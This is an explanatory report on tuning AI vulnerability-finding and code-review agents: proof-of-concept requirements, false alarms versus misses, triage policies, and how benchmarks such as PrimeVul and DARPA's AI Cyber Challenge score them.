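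In March 2026 OpenAI reported that, during the test period, false positive rates had fallen by more than 50% across all repositories and the rate of findings with overrated severity had fallen by more than 90%. In one case, repeated scans of the same code produced 84% less noise. All three figures compare the product with its earlier versions, so a 50% drop could mean going from 80% false to 40%, or from 10% to 5%. The figures don't separate the effect of validation from that of better models and better information from users, or show whether the product started missing more real flaws as it reported fewer false ones.

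Newer, larger figures are no easier to interpret. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) reports that by June, Codex Security had scanned over 30 million commits (sets of code changes) in more than 30,000 codebases. People had marked more than 70,000 findings as fixed, and automatic checks had judged over 500,000 fixed. Nobody can calculate precision from these counts without the total number of findings, and developers also fix bugs that aren't vulnerabilities.

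OpenAI also lists 858 issues identified in 41 open-source projects and 143 accepted patches. That is one accepted patch for every six issues, but the 858 issues include findings that still needed validation.

The only recall figure comes from OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark*, which reports that Aardvark found 92% of the known and deliberately planted flaws in a set of "golden" repositories. An agent that flagged every function would have scored 100%, so the figure is hard to interpret without the number of false alarms Aardvark raised in the same test, which OpenAI did not report.

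### Which flaws can agents reproduce?

Whether an agent can produce a working proof of concept depends on the type of flaw and on how much the agent knows about it. *PoCGen* (2025) produced working proofs for 395 (71%) of 560 known vulnerabilities in JavaScript packages. It did best on path traversal (access to files outside the permitted folder) and command injection, at over 79% each. Both have easily observed effects, since the program opens a forbidden file or runs the injected command.

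For web applications, *A Systematic Study on Generating Web Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts Using Large Language Models* (2025) found that models succeeded in generating a proof of concept only 8% of the time when they had only a description of the flaw. With the patch and details of the surrounding code, they succeeded 38% to 54% of the time, and the best methods reached 68% to 72%. A maintainer who receives a vague description may therefore have little to work from, which is another reason to ask the reporter for the proof.

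*Program Analysis Guided LLM Agent for Proof-of-Concept Generation* (2026) presents an LLM agent that used static analysis and feedback from sanitizers to beat the previous best agent by 132%. But the paper describes earlier success rates as "quite low", so more than doubling them may still leave many flaws without a working proof of concept.

Stronger models do better. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI offers only to approved defenders, reproduced 85.6% of the known vulnerabilities in a benchmark called CyberGym. In another benchmark, ExploitGym, it turned 39.5% of known vulnerabilities into attacks that ran unauthorised code. The comparison is rough because the benchmarks contain different flaws. Still, a project that demands a full attack will probably turn away many more real flaws than one that accepts a crash as proof. Neither benchmark measures how often the model would "prove" a false report,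 because every flaw in them was real.

Many attempts to reproduce a vulnerability fail for reasons unrelated to the flaw. *FORGE* (2026) cites the results of CVE-GENIE, a system that tried to reproduce 841 published vulnerabilities. It could not set up the software in 110 cases, ran out of time or money in 198, and hit other technical errors in 52, which together make up 43% of the attempts.

### Real misbehaviour that harms nobody

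A working proof of concept shows that the program does something unexpected, but not that an attacker could gain from it. The 45 findings curl received in November 2026 came with reproducers, but the maintainers confirmed only five as vulnerabilities. Some reproducible faults are harmless because they need a sequence of options that no real application is likely to use. Others occur every time, as Stenberg notes on the blog where *curl on OSS-Scanner* appears, so a developer whose application triggered them would notice immediately.

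Two problems that curl fixed in June 2026 show why a working proof of concept can't settle whether a bug is a vulnerability. Both involved web addresses with stray dots at the end, and both were easy to trigger. The first let a server set a cookie for every site under a suffix such as co.uk, which browsers and similar programs are supposed to forbid, and it received a CVE. The second needed an address ending in two dots, which the internet's naming system doesn't allow, so somebody would have to add one by hand on the machine running curl. Stenberg mentions no CVE for the second.

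AnyPoC's results also show that a reproduced and confirmed bug is not necessarily a vulnerability. It helped three researchers reduce about 2,700 reports to 121 new bugs, and developers have confirmed 108 of them. Only two of the 121 have CVE numbers, which is not a failure because the researchers were looking for bugs of every kind. Developers judged another two findings to be intended behaviour and improved the documentation instead.

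The test may also use the code in a way the program doesn't allow, as a faulty fuzzing harness can. Codex Security runs this risk when it tests small pieces of code, because the agent may leave out the part that checks the input. Zhao and colleagues rejected proofs that called internal functions when the bug could be shown through the public interface.

Permissions can also make a working proof of concept misleading. A test that runs as an administrator could reproduce some of the CodeQL false alarms that Sajadi and colleagues attribute to trusted users. In CNCF's example, performing a privileged action is not a vulnerability because the software already requires full control of the machine.

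A threat model can rule out findings that accurately describe documented behaviour, and a proof of concept can't replace it. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a week in which the security firm and OpenAI worked on 19 open-source projects. A general tool for removing false positives helped only to a point, but the security documentation of PyCA, a group of Python cryptography projects, was "dramatically effective" at reducing them. Trail of Bits gives no figures, and OpenAI is its partner, but the result fits curl's experience of accurate reports about documented behaviour.

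A working proof of concept also doesn't establish how severe a flaw is. Tong's demonstration of curl's HTTP/2 flaw worked, but the maintainers rated the flaw HIGH rather than CRITICAL because a real attack would be very difficult.

### Flaws that a strict rule would drop

Zhao and colleagues assume that a report with a valid proof of concept is true, but not that every true report can be proved. Their system, AnyPoC, failed to produce a valid proof for 34 or 35 of the 96 real bugs, depending on the underlying agent. If proof had been required, those bugs would have been missed. AnyPoC failed on 21% to 27% of the bugs that their own AI reporter had found, and on 46% to 50% of the bugs that people had reported. The second range may be a better guide, because AnyPoC had helped to identify the bugs in the first group.

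Some kinds of flaw are much harder to demonstrate than others:

- **Timing.** Some flaws appear only when two operations happen in a particular order. If that occurs once in 1,000 attempts, an agent that tries 1,000 times still has a 37% chance of never seeing it.
- **Weak cryptography.** A program that uses an outdated hashing method runs exactly as its developers intended. Showing the danger may take far more computing power than a reporter can afford.
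- **Access rules.** If the program shows one customer's invoice to another, nothing crashes. The tester needs to know who was supposed to see it. OpenAI notes that such flaws may involve no single dangerous operation, only a false assumption about the state of the system.
- **Unusual hardware.** The tester may not own the device on which the flaw appears.

A model's safeguards may also make it refuse to write an exploit. CNCF warns of this and expects the reporter to write the exploit instead. Requiring a proof of concept therefore favours people who can write an exploit themselves, or who have access to a less restricted model such as GPT-5.5-Cyber.

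*Ulysses* (2026) estimates that roughly half of a sample of published advisories lacked a proof that the flaw could be exploited. Some of these flaws may still have been provable, since people often withhold a proof to avoid helping attackers. But if maintainers had required a proof every time, they would probably have rejected some of the reports behind these advisories.

### Should projects require a proof or rank by it?

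CNCF tells bug finders that it will give low priority to reports without a proof, which is milder than refusing them. The difference between the two policies can be estimated from AnyPoC's results with Codex. Suppose a project receives 1,000 findings, 100 of them real.

| | Findings | Real | Chance of being real |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a proof | about 103 | 66 | 64% |
| Without a proof | about 897 | 34 | 4% |

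A strict rule that requires a working proof of concept discards all 897 unproved findings, including 34 real flaws. A ranking puts the 103 proved findings first and leaves the rest for later. About 4% of the unproved findings are real flaws. If each flaw is worth 20,000 dollars and the team has time to spare, that rate is well above the 0.75% threshold for checking them, and checking them all would bring a net benefit of about 550,000 dollars. If each flaw is worth 300 dollars, or the queue is full, 4% is far below the threshold, so the team would never reach the unproved findings and the two policies would have the same result.

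However, the 4% is an average over all types of flaw. Agents can usually demonstrate a command injection, so a missing proof is good evidence against one. It is almost no evidence against a timing flaw that the test could never have triggered, so the chance that such a finding is real stays at about 10%. A ranking can allow for this difference by lowering a finding's priority only as far as the failed test justifies, while a strict rule treats both findings the same way.

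Requiring proof with every report spares a project from storing unproved reports, comparing them with others and eventually answering them, which it would still have to do if it accepted them at low priority. It also gives reporters more reason to do the work themselves. A project could keep most of that incentive by requiring proof only for flaws that are easy to demonstrate, and otherwise asking the reporter to explain why a demonstration isn't possible.

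OpenAI's own tools do not require proof. According to OpenAI's *Scaling cyber defenders with Daybreak*, Codex Security validates findings "where practical". When it works through a backlog of existing alerts, its possible conclusions are that the evidence supports action, that the issue doesn't apply, or that someone needs to look further. Techzine's *OpenAI unveils Codex Security to detect vulnerabilities in AI code* reports that it also logs findings that fail the sandbox test so developers can search them for real flaws, though the logs help only if someone reads them.

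Li and colleagues built EVIDENT, a filter that dismisses a reported bug only if program analysis rules it out, so a bug doesn't have to be proven real to be kept. When they relaxed the limits on how the model could build its tests, the filter began to dismiss real bugs.

An auditor could report the findings that reproduce, dismiss those that analysis shows to be harmless, and rank the rest. The last group may be large, because many false alarms do not reproduce and EVIDENT cannot rule them out.

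## How should an agent be tuned for the job it does?

Whether an agent should report a doubtful finding depends on who will read it and what happens if nobody reads it. OpenAI uses an automated reviewer to check every code change its engineers propose. Trębacz and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that they had accepted "modestly reduced recall" from it in exchange for comments that developers would trust.

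### OpenAI's code reviewer

Most earlier AI reviewers saw only the lines a developer had changed and perhaps a little surrounding code. With only the changed lines, GPT-5 found many important problems but also raised many false alarms. When Trębacz and colleagues gave the model the whole repository and let it run code, it found more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. Training a model specifically for review improved the results further.

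Better information and training can reduce both missed vulnerabilities and false alarms, while instructions mainly trade one for the other. A reviewer told to "share as many findings as possible" catches more real bugs but makes more false claims than one told to report only critical problems that are certain to break something. Developers can set the balance for each project in AGENTS.md, a file of instructions for AI agents kept with the code.

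By October 2025 the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 outside changes a day, and over 80% of reactions to its comments were positive. At OpenAI, authors changed their code after 52.7% of its comments. The rate was 53% when people wrote the change and 46% when Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, wrote all of it.

These rates don't measure precision. An author may ignore a correct but trivial comment, or follow a wrong one because that is easier than arguing. Authors also misjudge comments. In a talk about the reviewer, Trębacz recalled dismissing comments on their own code, then finding after an hour's work that Codex was right.

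The lower rate for AI-written changes could mean that the comments were less accurate, or that people cared less about code they had not written. Another test suggests the reviewer does have more trouble with AI-written code. It found a smaller share of the known bugs there than in human-written code, and its results worsened faster when it had less computing time. The same underlying model writes and reviews the code, so it may miss the same bugs in review that it missed while writing. OpenAI watches for this and had seen no sign that the reviewer was becoming less effective.

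*Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026), a more recent study from outside OpenAI, examined 54,713 comments by AI reviewers on open-source Python projects. Developers marked 54.8% of Codex's comments as resolved, compared with 67.2% for Cursor and 72.9% for GitHub Copilot. The tools comment on different things, so these rates don't show that Copilot was the most accurate. A fifth of Copilot's resolved comments were about documentation, while 89% of Codex's were about code that did not work properly.

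Cynthia and colleagues also read 470 discussions of unresolved comments. In 114 of them, the developer had accepted the comment without marking it resolved. In another 112, the developer had written the code that way on purpose, and in 67 the comment was wrong. The reviewers therefore flagged deliberate choices they didn't know about more often than they made plain mistakes.

Writing those choices down helps. *Custom Code Review rules for Codex* (Srikanth, 2026) describes an OpenAI test of rules kept in AGENTS.md, such as a ban on renaming a message that other software listens for. With the rules, Codex found 98% of the problems it was supposed to report, compared with 58.3% in the control. The test included harmless changes to see whether the rules caused needless comments, but Srikanth gives no false alarm rate. In OpenAI's own repositories, short rules about particular code worked better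 than broad rules, which easily created noise.

### Why OpenAI wants more alarms during training

OpenAI tolerates more false alarms from the checks that grade a model's code during training, since no developer has to read the alarms. These checks can use extra information about the task, so they don't have to infer what the developer wanted. A missed bug is also more harmful at this stage, because the model may learn to write similar bugs.

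A model that learns to pass an over-sensitive checker may start writing overcautious code that annoys users, which is why OpenAI trains its reviewer separately.

OpenAI faced the same choice with CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4 that criticised ChatGPT's answers to help the people grading them. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) found in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* that critiques listing more problems were more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include an invented one. To choose among 28 candidate critiques of each answer, their system scored each critique for quality and added an adjustable bonus for every problem it listed. Raising the bonus favoured longer critiques, so the researchers could accept more false claims in order to catch more real bugs, without retraining the model.

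"LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs" does not identify the best setting for CriticGPT, because finding it would have meant repeating a whole training process at each setting, which was too expensive. The paper does report that a person working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer invented ones. People often deleted the model's comments but less often added their own, so they were better at removing false alarms than at finding bugs the model had missed.

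### When people trust a clean review

A reviewer tuned for precision more often reports no problems, and people may take this as approval. Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance "a serious risk", and Trębacz said in the talk that people were already starting to depend on the reviewer to verify code. A developer quoted in *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) worried that colleagues would ignore other problems, assuming that "the bot would have written it".

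Over-reliance on an AI reviewer can cancel its benefit. Suppose a person alone catches 60% of serious flaws, and the AI independently catches 50%. Together they catch 80%. If the person becomes less careful and catches only 20%, the two together catch 60%, the same as the person originally caught alone.

No study here measures how much attention people lose, but many developers worry about it. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company in July and August 2026. Of those who answered the relevant questions, 54% said that AI comments missed important issues at least half the time, and 46% worried at least half the time that their own review had been inadequate because they had relied on AI. Developers had found useful remedies for most problems with AI review, but not for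 over-reliance. Even so, 78% thought AI had improved the quality of their reviews, and 4% thought it had made them worse.

Liu and Gao summarise studies of other kinds of automation in which people overlooked problems that an automated aid had not flagged, and followed its advice when it was wrong. Explanations can make people rely on the aid too much, unless checking the explanation is much easier than doing the task. People rely on the aid less if they have to decide for themselves before seeing its answer.

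People also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) showed this with simulated airport baggage screening. Volunteers missed about 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but about 30% when only one image in 100 did. Reading code is a different task, so the numbers may not carry over, but someone who has rejected 99 findings in a row may well give the next one too little attention.

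For some code, these risks justify many more false alarms. According to Willison, the team behind Anthropic's Claude Code still reviews critical changes by hand and relies increasingly on automated review for the "outer layers" of the product. CriticGPT also showed that criticism can be useful even when it is usually wrong. When it criticised answers that one grader had called flawless, people who read its criticism found a serious problem in 24% of cases. Without a critique, another grader marked down only 6% of "flawless" answers as severely. The comparison is rough because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had criticised.

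### What each control does to the two errors

| Control | Effect on misses | Effect on false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt that asks for fewer, surer findings | More | Fewer |
| Higher confidence cut-off | More | Fewer |
| Repeated runs, keeping every finding | Fewer | More |
| Second model that tries to disprove findings | Usually a few more | Fewer |
| More computing time per review | Fewer, up to a point | Fewer |
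| Written threat model | More, if it leaves out a real danger | Fewer |
| Feedback from maintainers | Often more | Fewer |

Prompts can greatly change how an agent behaves. Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) found in *CR-Bench* that agents designed to identify every hidden issue could produce a lot of noise. Existing reviewers also differ widely. On the *OpenCodeReview* (2026) benchmark, Codex found 5% of the known issues with 28% precision, while Claude Code, running Claude 4.6 Opus or Qwen3.7-Max, found 23% to 29% with only 7% to 8% precision.

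Out of 100 known issues, Codex would find five in about 18 comments, while Claude Code, at the middle of its range, would find 26 in about 347. Choosing Claude Code would mean reading 329 more comments to find 21 more issues, so each extra comment would have about a 6% chance of being right. At the checking costs used earlier, that chance is too low to justify checking the comment for a bug worth $1,000 but more than high enough for a flaw worth $20,000. The true chance may be higher, because the benchmark counts a comment as right only if it matches a known issue.

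Telling an agent to report only serious problems can also make it leave out some serious ones. CodeRabbit, which sells an AI code reviewer, found that Claude Opus 4.8 reported 29 critical issues, compared with 35 from its existing system. CodeRabbit suspects that the model follows such instructions more literally than earlier models did, and omits findings when it is unsure how severe they are. If so, it is safer to ask for every finding with a severity and a probability, then apply the cut-off in a separate step, so that the discarded findings can still be checked.

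**A confidence cut-off** works only if the agent's probabilities rank real findings above false ones. The cut-off can vary with the code being audited. Anthropic's *Code Review*, the manual for another AI reviewer, suggests telling that reviewer to report problems in minor scripts only if they are severe and nearly certain.

**Repeated runs** find flaws that one run misses by chance. Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) reports that a single run of its early auditing agent found only about half of the bugs that several runs found together, and mostly the simpler ones. Extra runs also add false alarms. Keeping only findings that appear in several runs would remove many of these, but also the subtle flaws that made the extra runs worthwhile.

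A second model works better as a verifier if it has a narrow job. Cloudflare uses different models for finding and validating flaws so that they are less likely to share oversights. Its validator can't report findings of its own and only tries to disprove those it receives. The filter in *OpenCodeReview* is more cautious and drops a comment only if the changed code directly contradicts it. This keeps correct comments that depend on code elsewhere in the project. Liu and Gao's experiments showed that a verifier should also separately check any assurance from another tool.

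More computing time helped OpenAI's reviewer mainly by reducing false alarms. Even with little computing time, the reviewer found a large share of the serious bugs that people had already confirmed. The test counted only known bugs, so it couldn't show whether extra time uncovered new ones. Cost limits how often a team can run a thorough review. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that a review takes 20 minutes on average and costs 15 to 25 dollars.

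A threat model removes findings that are accurate but harmless. Cloudflare's agents must state who the attacker is and what protection the flaw breaks before they can report anything. This rules out findings such as a user with permission to write to a database being able to write to it. But an agent that treats the threat model as complete may ignore a danger that the person who wrote the model forgot. Cloudflare reduces this risk by letting its agents add new kinds of attack for each project.

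**Feedback** from maintainers biases an agent towards reporting less, because they can only react to what it reports. Anthropic tunes its AI reviewer using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings on its comments. Users may give a false alarm a thumbs-down, but they can't respond to a missed flaw until somebody finds it. Teams can correct for this by also giving the agent every flaw it missed that someone else later found.

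### Commenting on every code change

False alarms are the main concern when an agent comments on every change, because developers see its comments all day and most changes contain no serious flaw. But the agent should not use a single threshold for every comment. The next table applies the earlier formula to a comment that takes $10 worth of time to check. In the middle column, a false alarm costs another $20 in annoyance. In the last column, it costs $500, because developers start ignoring later comments that are correct.

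| Benefit of catching the problem | Threshold if a false alarm costs $20 | Threshold if it costs $500 |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | 43% | 93% |
| $1,000 | 3% | 34% |
| $20,000 | 0.15% | 2.5% |

If developers are close to giving up on the tool, the agent should post a minor comment only when it is almost certainly right. A possible login bypass is worth checking even if there is only a 3% chance that it is real. But posting many such unlikely findings as ordinary comments would wear out developers' patience, so the agent could instead send them to a security engineer who expects most of them to be wrong and has time set aside to check them.

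The agent can safely drop minor comments on its own. Anthropic's manual suggests capping them at five per review and giving only a count of the rest. The agent should keep a record of any serious suspicions it leaves out. It should not approve changes to sensitive code. Anthropic's reviewer never approves or blocks a change, although a project can add its own rule to block one.

Newman and colleagues found that developers rated a check before human review as the most helpful remedy, because it clears away simple mistakes. Code authors can run the agent at that stage and fix what it finds. For sensitive code, a human reviewer should then read the change and reach a verdict before opening the agent's comments.

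### Auditing a product before release

Misses matter more in a one-off audit, since the team has set aside time to check findings and attackers may be the next to find whatever the team overlooks. Cloudflare tunes its searching agents to over-report, including small weaknesses that might each fall below the reporting threshold if judged alone but that an attacker might combine into a serious attack.

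The team should run several searches, preferably with different models, and combine the results before filtering them. It can then use what the last run added to decide whether another is worthwhile. Suppose the last run produced 41 new findings, one of them a real flaw worth $20,000. At the costs given earlier, checking them all costs $4,100, and the 40 false alarms cost another $2,000. The team could therefore spend up to $13,900 on computing time for a similar run without losing money, though later runs will usually find less.

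The agent should rank its findings and let people decide which to dismiss, except where program analysis rules a finding out. Cloudflare is stricter and treats any finding without a working proof of concept as fake, which risks losing flaws that are hard to demonstrate. A "wishlist" partly addresses this by letting agents ask for whatever they lack, such as a machine running FreeBSD. Once a person supplies it, the system repeats the task. Agents had added to the list 25,472 times across 128 code repositories, so without it Cloudflare could have rejected many findings just because the agent lacked a tool.

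Audits on this scale are too slow to run on every code change. Cloudflare's longest took just over 14 hours, so the company runs them periodically and recommends smaller systems for individual changes.

### Reporting flaws to strangers' projects

When an agent searches somebody else's software uninvited, the maintainers have to deal with its false alarms. The sender can't see how busy they are, so it should assume their queue is full unless they have asked for unchecked findings. In the earlier example of a full queue, a flaw worth $20,000 needed a 21% chance of being real to justify a report, and one worth $5,000 would need 82%.

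The sender can lower these thresholds by including a reproducer. If it cuts the maintainers' checking time from two hours to half an hour, the threshold drops to 21% for the 5,000-dollar flaw and to about 5% for the 20,000-dollar flaw. The sender can also check a finding against the project's published rules. CyberScoop reports that many submissions to GitHub rely on unrealistic attacks or describe issues that GitHub has already listed as ineligible. An agent could filter out most of the ineligible ones by reading the list.

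The agent may discard weak findings by itself here, because discarding them leaves the project no worse off than if nobody had searched. It should show a person any severe flaw it suspects but can't confirm, and it shouldn't send reports without a person's approval. A person who reads the code before sending a report can answer the maintainers' questions and will probably notice if 20 findings all depend on the same mistake.

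### Sorting an incoming queue

When an agent handles incoming vulnerability reports, the worst error is dismissing a real flaw, because somebody has already done the hard work of finding it. The reporter may not try again or, if less honest, may sell the flaw. The agent should therefore rank the reports and let people decide which flaws are real.

An agent that triages vulnerability reports can save reviewers much of their time. Ordinary code, without a model, can check whether the files named in a report exist, as Cloudflare's system does for its own findings. The agent can group probable duplicates, so that a person reads one report and confirms that the others match. Cloudflare also uses an agent to separate flaws that attackers could exploit now from real flaws that they can't currently reach. The unreachable flaws go lower in the queue, but a later change to the software could move them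 up again.

If reports arrive faster than people can read them, some will in effect be dismissed. The rule for choosing which to dismiss should depend on severity. A project might have a person read every report of a possible HIGH or CRITICAL flaw unless the agent puts the chance that the flaw is real below 1%, but let the agent close a report of a LOW flaw if that chance is below 40%. The agent should estimate the severity itself, since reporters tend to exaggerate it. It should also give its reason for closing a report, so that the reporter can object.

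Random checks show how many real flaws such a rule discards. Suppose the agent has dismissed 1,000 reports, and people check 60 of them at random and find no real flaws. They can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the dismissed reports were real, but nearly 50 real flaws could still have been lost. Lowering the limit to 1% would take about 300 checks, or 600 hours at two hours each.

Few teams have time to check every report an agent dismisses, so they should concentrate on those that claim a serious flaw. If 50 of 1,000 dismissed reports did so, people could check all 50 in 100 hours and check only a sample of the rest. When they find a real flaw, they should reopen other reports that the agent dismissed for the same reason.

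The people doing these checks should not know which reports the agent dismissed, or they may just agree with it. The team can hide the agent's verdicts and mix the sample into the ordinary queue. Checkers will also see real flaws more often than if they reviewed only dismissed reports, which may make them less likely to overlook one.

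## How should an agent be tested when the errors cost different amounts?

Suppose a team tries two auditors on code with 50 real flaws. Auditor A finds 90% of them and raises 200 false alarms, while auditor B finds 70% and raises 20. A misses five flaws and B misses 15, so A catches ten more flaws but raises 180 more false alarms. A is better only if missing one flaw is worse than raising 18 false alarms.

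At the checking costs used earlier, the two auditors produce the same net gain when each flaw is worth 2,800 dollars. If each flaw is worth 20,000 dollars, A gains 172,000 dollars more than B. If each is worth 300 dollars, B gains 4,000 dollars and A loses 21,000. The test results are the same in both cases, so no score that ignores the value of a flaw can identify the better auditor in both.

### What a single score assumes

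Many papers report F1, which combines precision and recall into one number. It is a special case of F-beta:

*F*β = (1 + β²) × finds / [(1 + β²) × finds + β² × misses + false alarms].

Here "finds" means real flaws found, and β² is the weight of a miss relative to a false alarm. F1 sets β to 1, so it gives both errors the same weight. Auditor A has an F1 of 0.31 and B has 0.67. With F2, which gives a miss four times the weight of a false alarm, B still scores higher, with 0.69 to A's 0.51.

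Expected cost is simpler:

cost = misses × cost of a miss + false alarms × cost of a false alarm.

Expected cost and F-beta can rank two auditors differently even with the same weights. If a miss costs as much as 15 false alarms, A's errors cost as much as 275 false alarms and B's as much as 245, so B is better. But F-beta with β² set to 15 ranks A higher, at 0.72 to B's 0.70. F-beta compares the errors with the number of flaws found, so an auditor that finds more flaws can make more errors and keep the same score. Someone who has to pay for the errors should use expected cost.

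Expected cost assumes that all misses are equally harmful and all false alarms equally burdensome. These assumptions fail when flaws differ in severity or the triage queue is full. It also applies only to code with about the same share of flaws as the test code. A test report should therefore give the raw counts of finds, misses and false alarms, by severity if possible, so that readers can apply their own costs.

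A useless detector can also score well on F1. *AEGIS* (2026) gives the example of a test with 435 vulnerable functions and 435 repaired ones. A detector that labels all 870 functions vulnerable has an F1 of 0.67, although it flags every repaired function.

### Fixing the false alarm rate first

Ding and colleagues proposed a different measure for PrimeVul, their dataset of vulnerable and benign functions. The tester first decides how many false alarms are tolerable, then counts the misses:

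vulnerability detection score = miss rate when the false positive rate is at most 0.5%.

The detector scores each function on how likely it is to be vulnerable. The tester raises the cut-off until the detector flags no more than 0.5% of the benign functions, then counts the vulnerable functions that score below the cut-off, so a lower result is better.

PrimeVul's test set has 695 vulnerable functions and 25,216 benign ones, so a false-alarm limit of 0.5% allows 126 false alarms. In 2024, the best of five models that Ding and colleagues trained on PrimeVul missed 89% of the vulnerable functions at that limit, finding about 78, even though its accuracy was 97%.

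The 0.5% limit is a judgment about what users will tolerate. In a program with 10,000 functions and 20 flaws, it would still allow about 50 false alarms. The measure also works only for a detector with an adjustable cut-off. An agent that explores a codebase and returns a list of findings may not have one, although a tester could ask it to attach a probability to each finding.

Current models far exceed the 0.5% limit on false positives when they judge single functions. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) found rates of 15% to 46% among leading general models, or 30 to 92 times the limit. A specialised model did better, at 9.7%, but the paper argues for building such models, so the comparison may not be neutral.

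### Showing the flawed and the repaired version

A detector can score well by recognising code that looks risky, such as anything that copies memory. Paired tests check for this by showing the detector a vulnerable function and, separately, the same function after the fix. In PrimeVul, the two versions share at least 80% of their text. Each pair has four possible outcomes: the detector gets both right, flags both, clears both, or flags only the fixed version.

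The main score, "pair-correct", is the share of pairs where the detector gets both right. Guessing complicates it. A detector that flags every function with the same probability *p*, regardless of the code, gets both versions right with probability *p*(1 − *p*), and reverses them equally often. With *p* at one half, it is right on 25% of pairs. Subtracting the reversed pairs removes this effect:

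net score = share correct − share reversed.

This equals the share of vulnerable functions flagged minus the share of repaired functions flagged, and it averages zero for any guesser.

Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, ran seven large models on six sets of pairs. Pair-correct was between 6% and 25% for every model on every set. The next table gives some of the results on their largest set, a sample of 1,000 pairs:

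| Model | Both right | Both flagged | Both cleared | Reversed | Net score | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 25.4% | 53.0% | 17.9% | 3.7% | 21.7 | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.7% | 53.3% | 27.1% | 1.9% | 15.8 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.7% | 44.3% | 23.7% | 11.2% | 9.5 | 0.59 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.1% | 81.9% | 5.1% | 1.9% | 9.2 | 0.67 |

GPT-5.2 had the highest F1 of the seven models because it flagged 93% of the vulnerable functions and 84% of the repaired ones. Across all models and sets, F1 rose and fell with the share of vulnerable-repaired pairs in which the model flagged both versions, and was almost unrelated to the share it got right. The small model Qwen3-8B got more pairs right than Claude Opus 4.8, but it also reversed six times as many, flagging only the repaired version.

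AI auditors found hundreds of real flaws in curl and Firefox in 2026, which seems hard to reconcile with these results. One reason for the difference is that the tests show each function alone, while many functions are vulnerable only because of how other code calls them. *VulAgent* (2025) describes a system built on GPT-4o whose pair-correct score on PrimeVul rose from 17.5% to 28.7% when it received the surrounding code too. An agent can also open other files and run the program. Labs have released stronger models since this test. A repaired function is the hardest kind of safe code to recognize as safe, so the 84% is a poor guide to how often GPT-5.2 would flag ordinary code.

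Paired tests are still a good check on the argument that a miss does so much harm that false alarms hardly matter. *MultiVer* (2026) makes this argument for a system that flagged 82 of 100 vulnerable samples, but the system also flagged 86 of 102 repaired samples (84%). On this test, then, an alarm gave no evidence of a flaw. If the harm from a miss justifies reading all the code the system flags, it also justifies reading the code it doesn't flag.

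### How the AI Cyber Challenge penalised false alarms

The largest test to penalise false alarms was the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In the final, whose results came out in August 2025, seven teams' systems spent about 143 hours searching real open-source projects in which the organisers had planted flaws, and trying to patch what they found, without human help.

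AIxCC's *AFC Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) sets out the points. An input that reproducibly crashed the program earned up to two, a working patch up to six, and a correct verdict on a static analyser's report up to one. These values fell to half by the deadline. Teams could also earn points by matching crashes with patches, and lost points for wrong matches. The organisers then multiplied a team's total on each challenge by

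1 − (1 − *r*)⁴,

where *r* is the share of its submissions that were accurate. Crashes that did not reproduce counted as inaccurate, as did patches that fixed nothing and duplicate patches. A duplicate crash had no effect on *r*.

| Accurate submissions | Share of points kept |
|---|---|
| 90% | 99.99% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 40% | 87% |
| 20% | 59% |
| 10% | 34% |

An accurate team could therefore guess a lot with little penalty. Suppose it has ten correct crashes worth two points each and adds ten guesses, one of them right. Its accuracy falls from 100% to 55%, but its score rises from 20 points to 21.1. Another ten guesses with one success would lower the score to 20.9. A maintainer would still have to read all nine wrong guesses in the first batch, however good the team's other reports were.

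The multiplier also couldn't penalise false alarms on code without flaws. A team with no points on a challenge has no score to reduce, so submitting only false findings gives the same score as submitting nothing. Eight of the 48 scored challenges had no planted flaw.

Even the mild accuracy penalty in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge changed the ranking. *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that Theori had about 227 points before penalties and Trail of Bits had 220. Only 62% of Theori's crash submissions and 32% of its patches were accurate, so it lost 16.3 points and fell to third, behind Trail of Bits. That halved its prize from 3 million dollars to 1.5 million. Most of Theori's invalid submissions came in bursts on a few challenges. Team Atlanta won easily with 393 points, mainly because its system kept running while others broke down.

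DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the teams together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43. DARPA had first put the number of planted flaws at 70. The correction lowered the miss rate from 23% to 14% without any new finds, so even organisers who plant the flaws themselves can get the total wrong.

All seven teams missed those 14%, and each team missed others as well. Some systems found one planted flaw but discarded valid proofs of it, because they tried each input once and the program crashed only on the second run. The organisers ran each input 100 times. The test may also have been easier than real auditing, since ordinary fuzzing found 34 of the 63 flaws when Zhang and colleagues tried it under good conditions.

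AIxCC accepted any reproducible crash as a vulnerability, which avoided arguments over the definition and made scoring fast and objective. As a result, its accuracy figures can't be compared with the share of reports that curl's maintainers confirm.

### What the agent benchmarks reward

Most benchmarks for security agents count only successes. The following table compares four tests from 2025 and 2026:

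| Test | What the agent does | Does it include code without the flaw? | Are false alarms penalised? | Leading result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLoc Bench | Names the vulnerable files in a project | Yes, the patched project | Yes, in a separate score | File F1 of 0.229 |
| VulnGym | Traces a described flaw through a project | No | Not in the main task | 23% of hard cases |
| CyberGym | Triggers a described flaw | Only to check that the input stops working after the fix | No | 86% |
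| AIxCC final | Finds and patches flaws | Yes, eight challenges | Only if the team also scores | 54 of 63, all teams combined |

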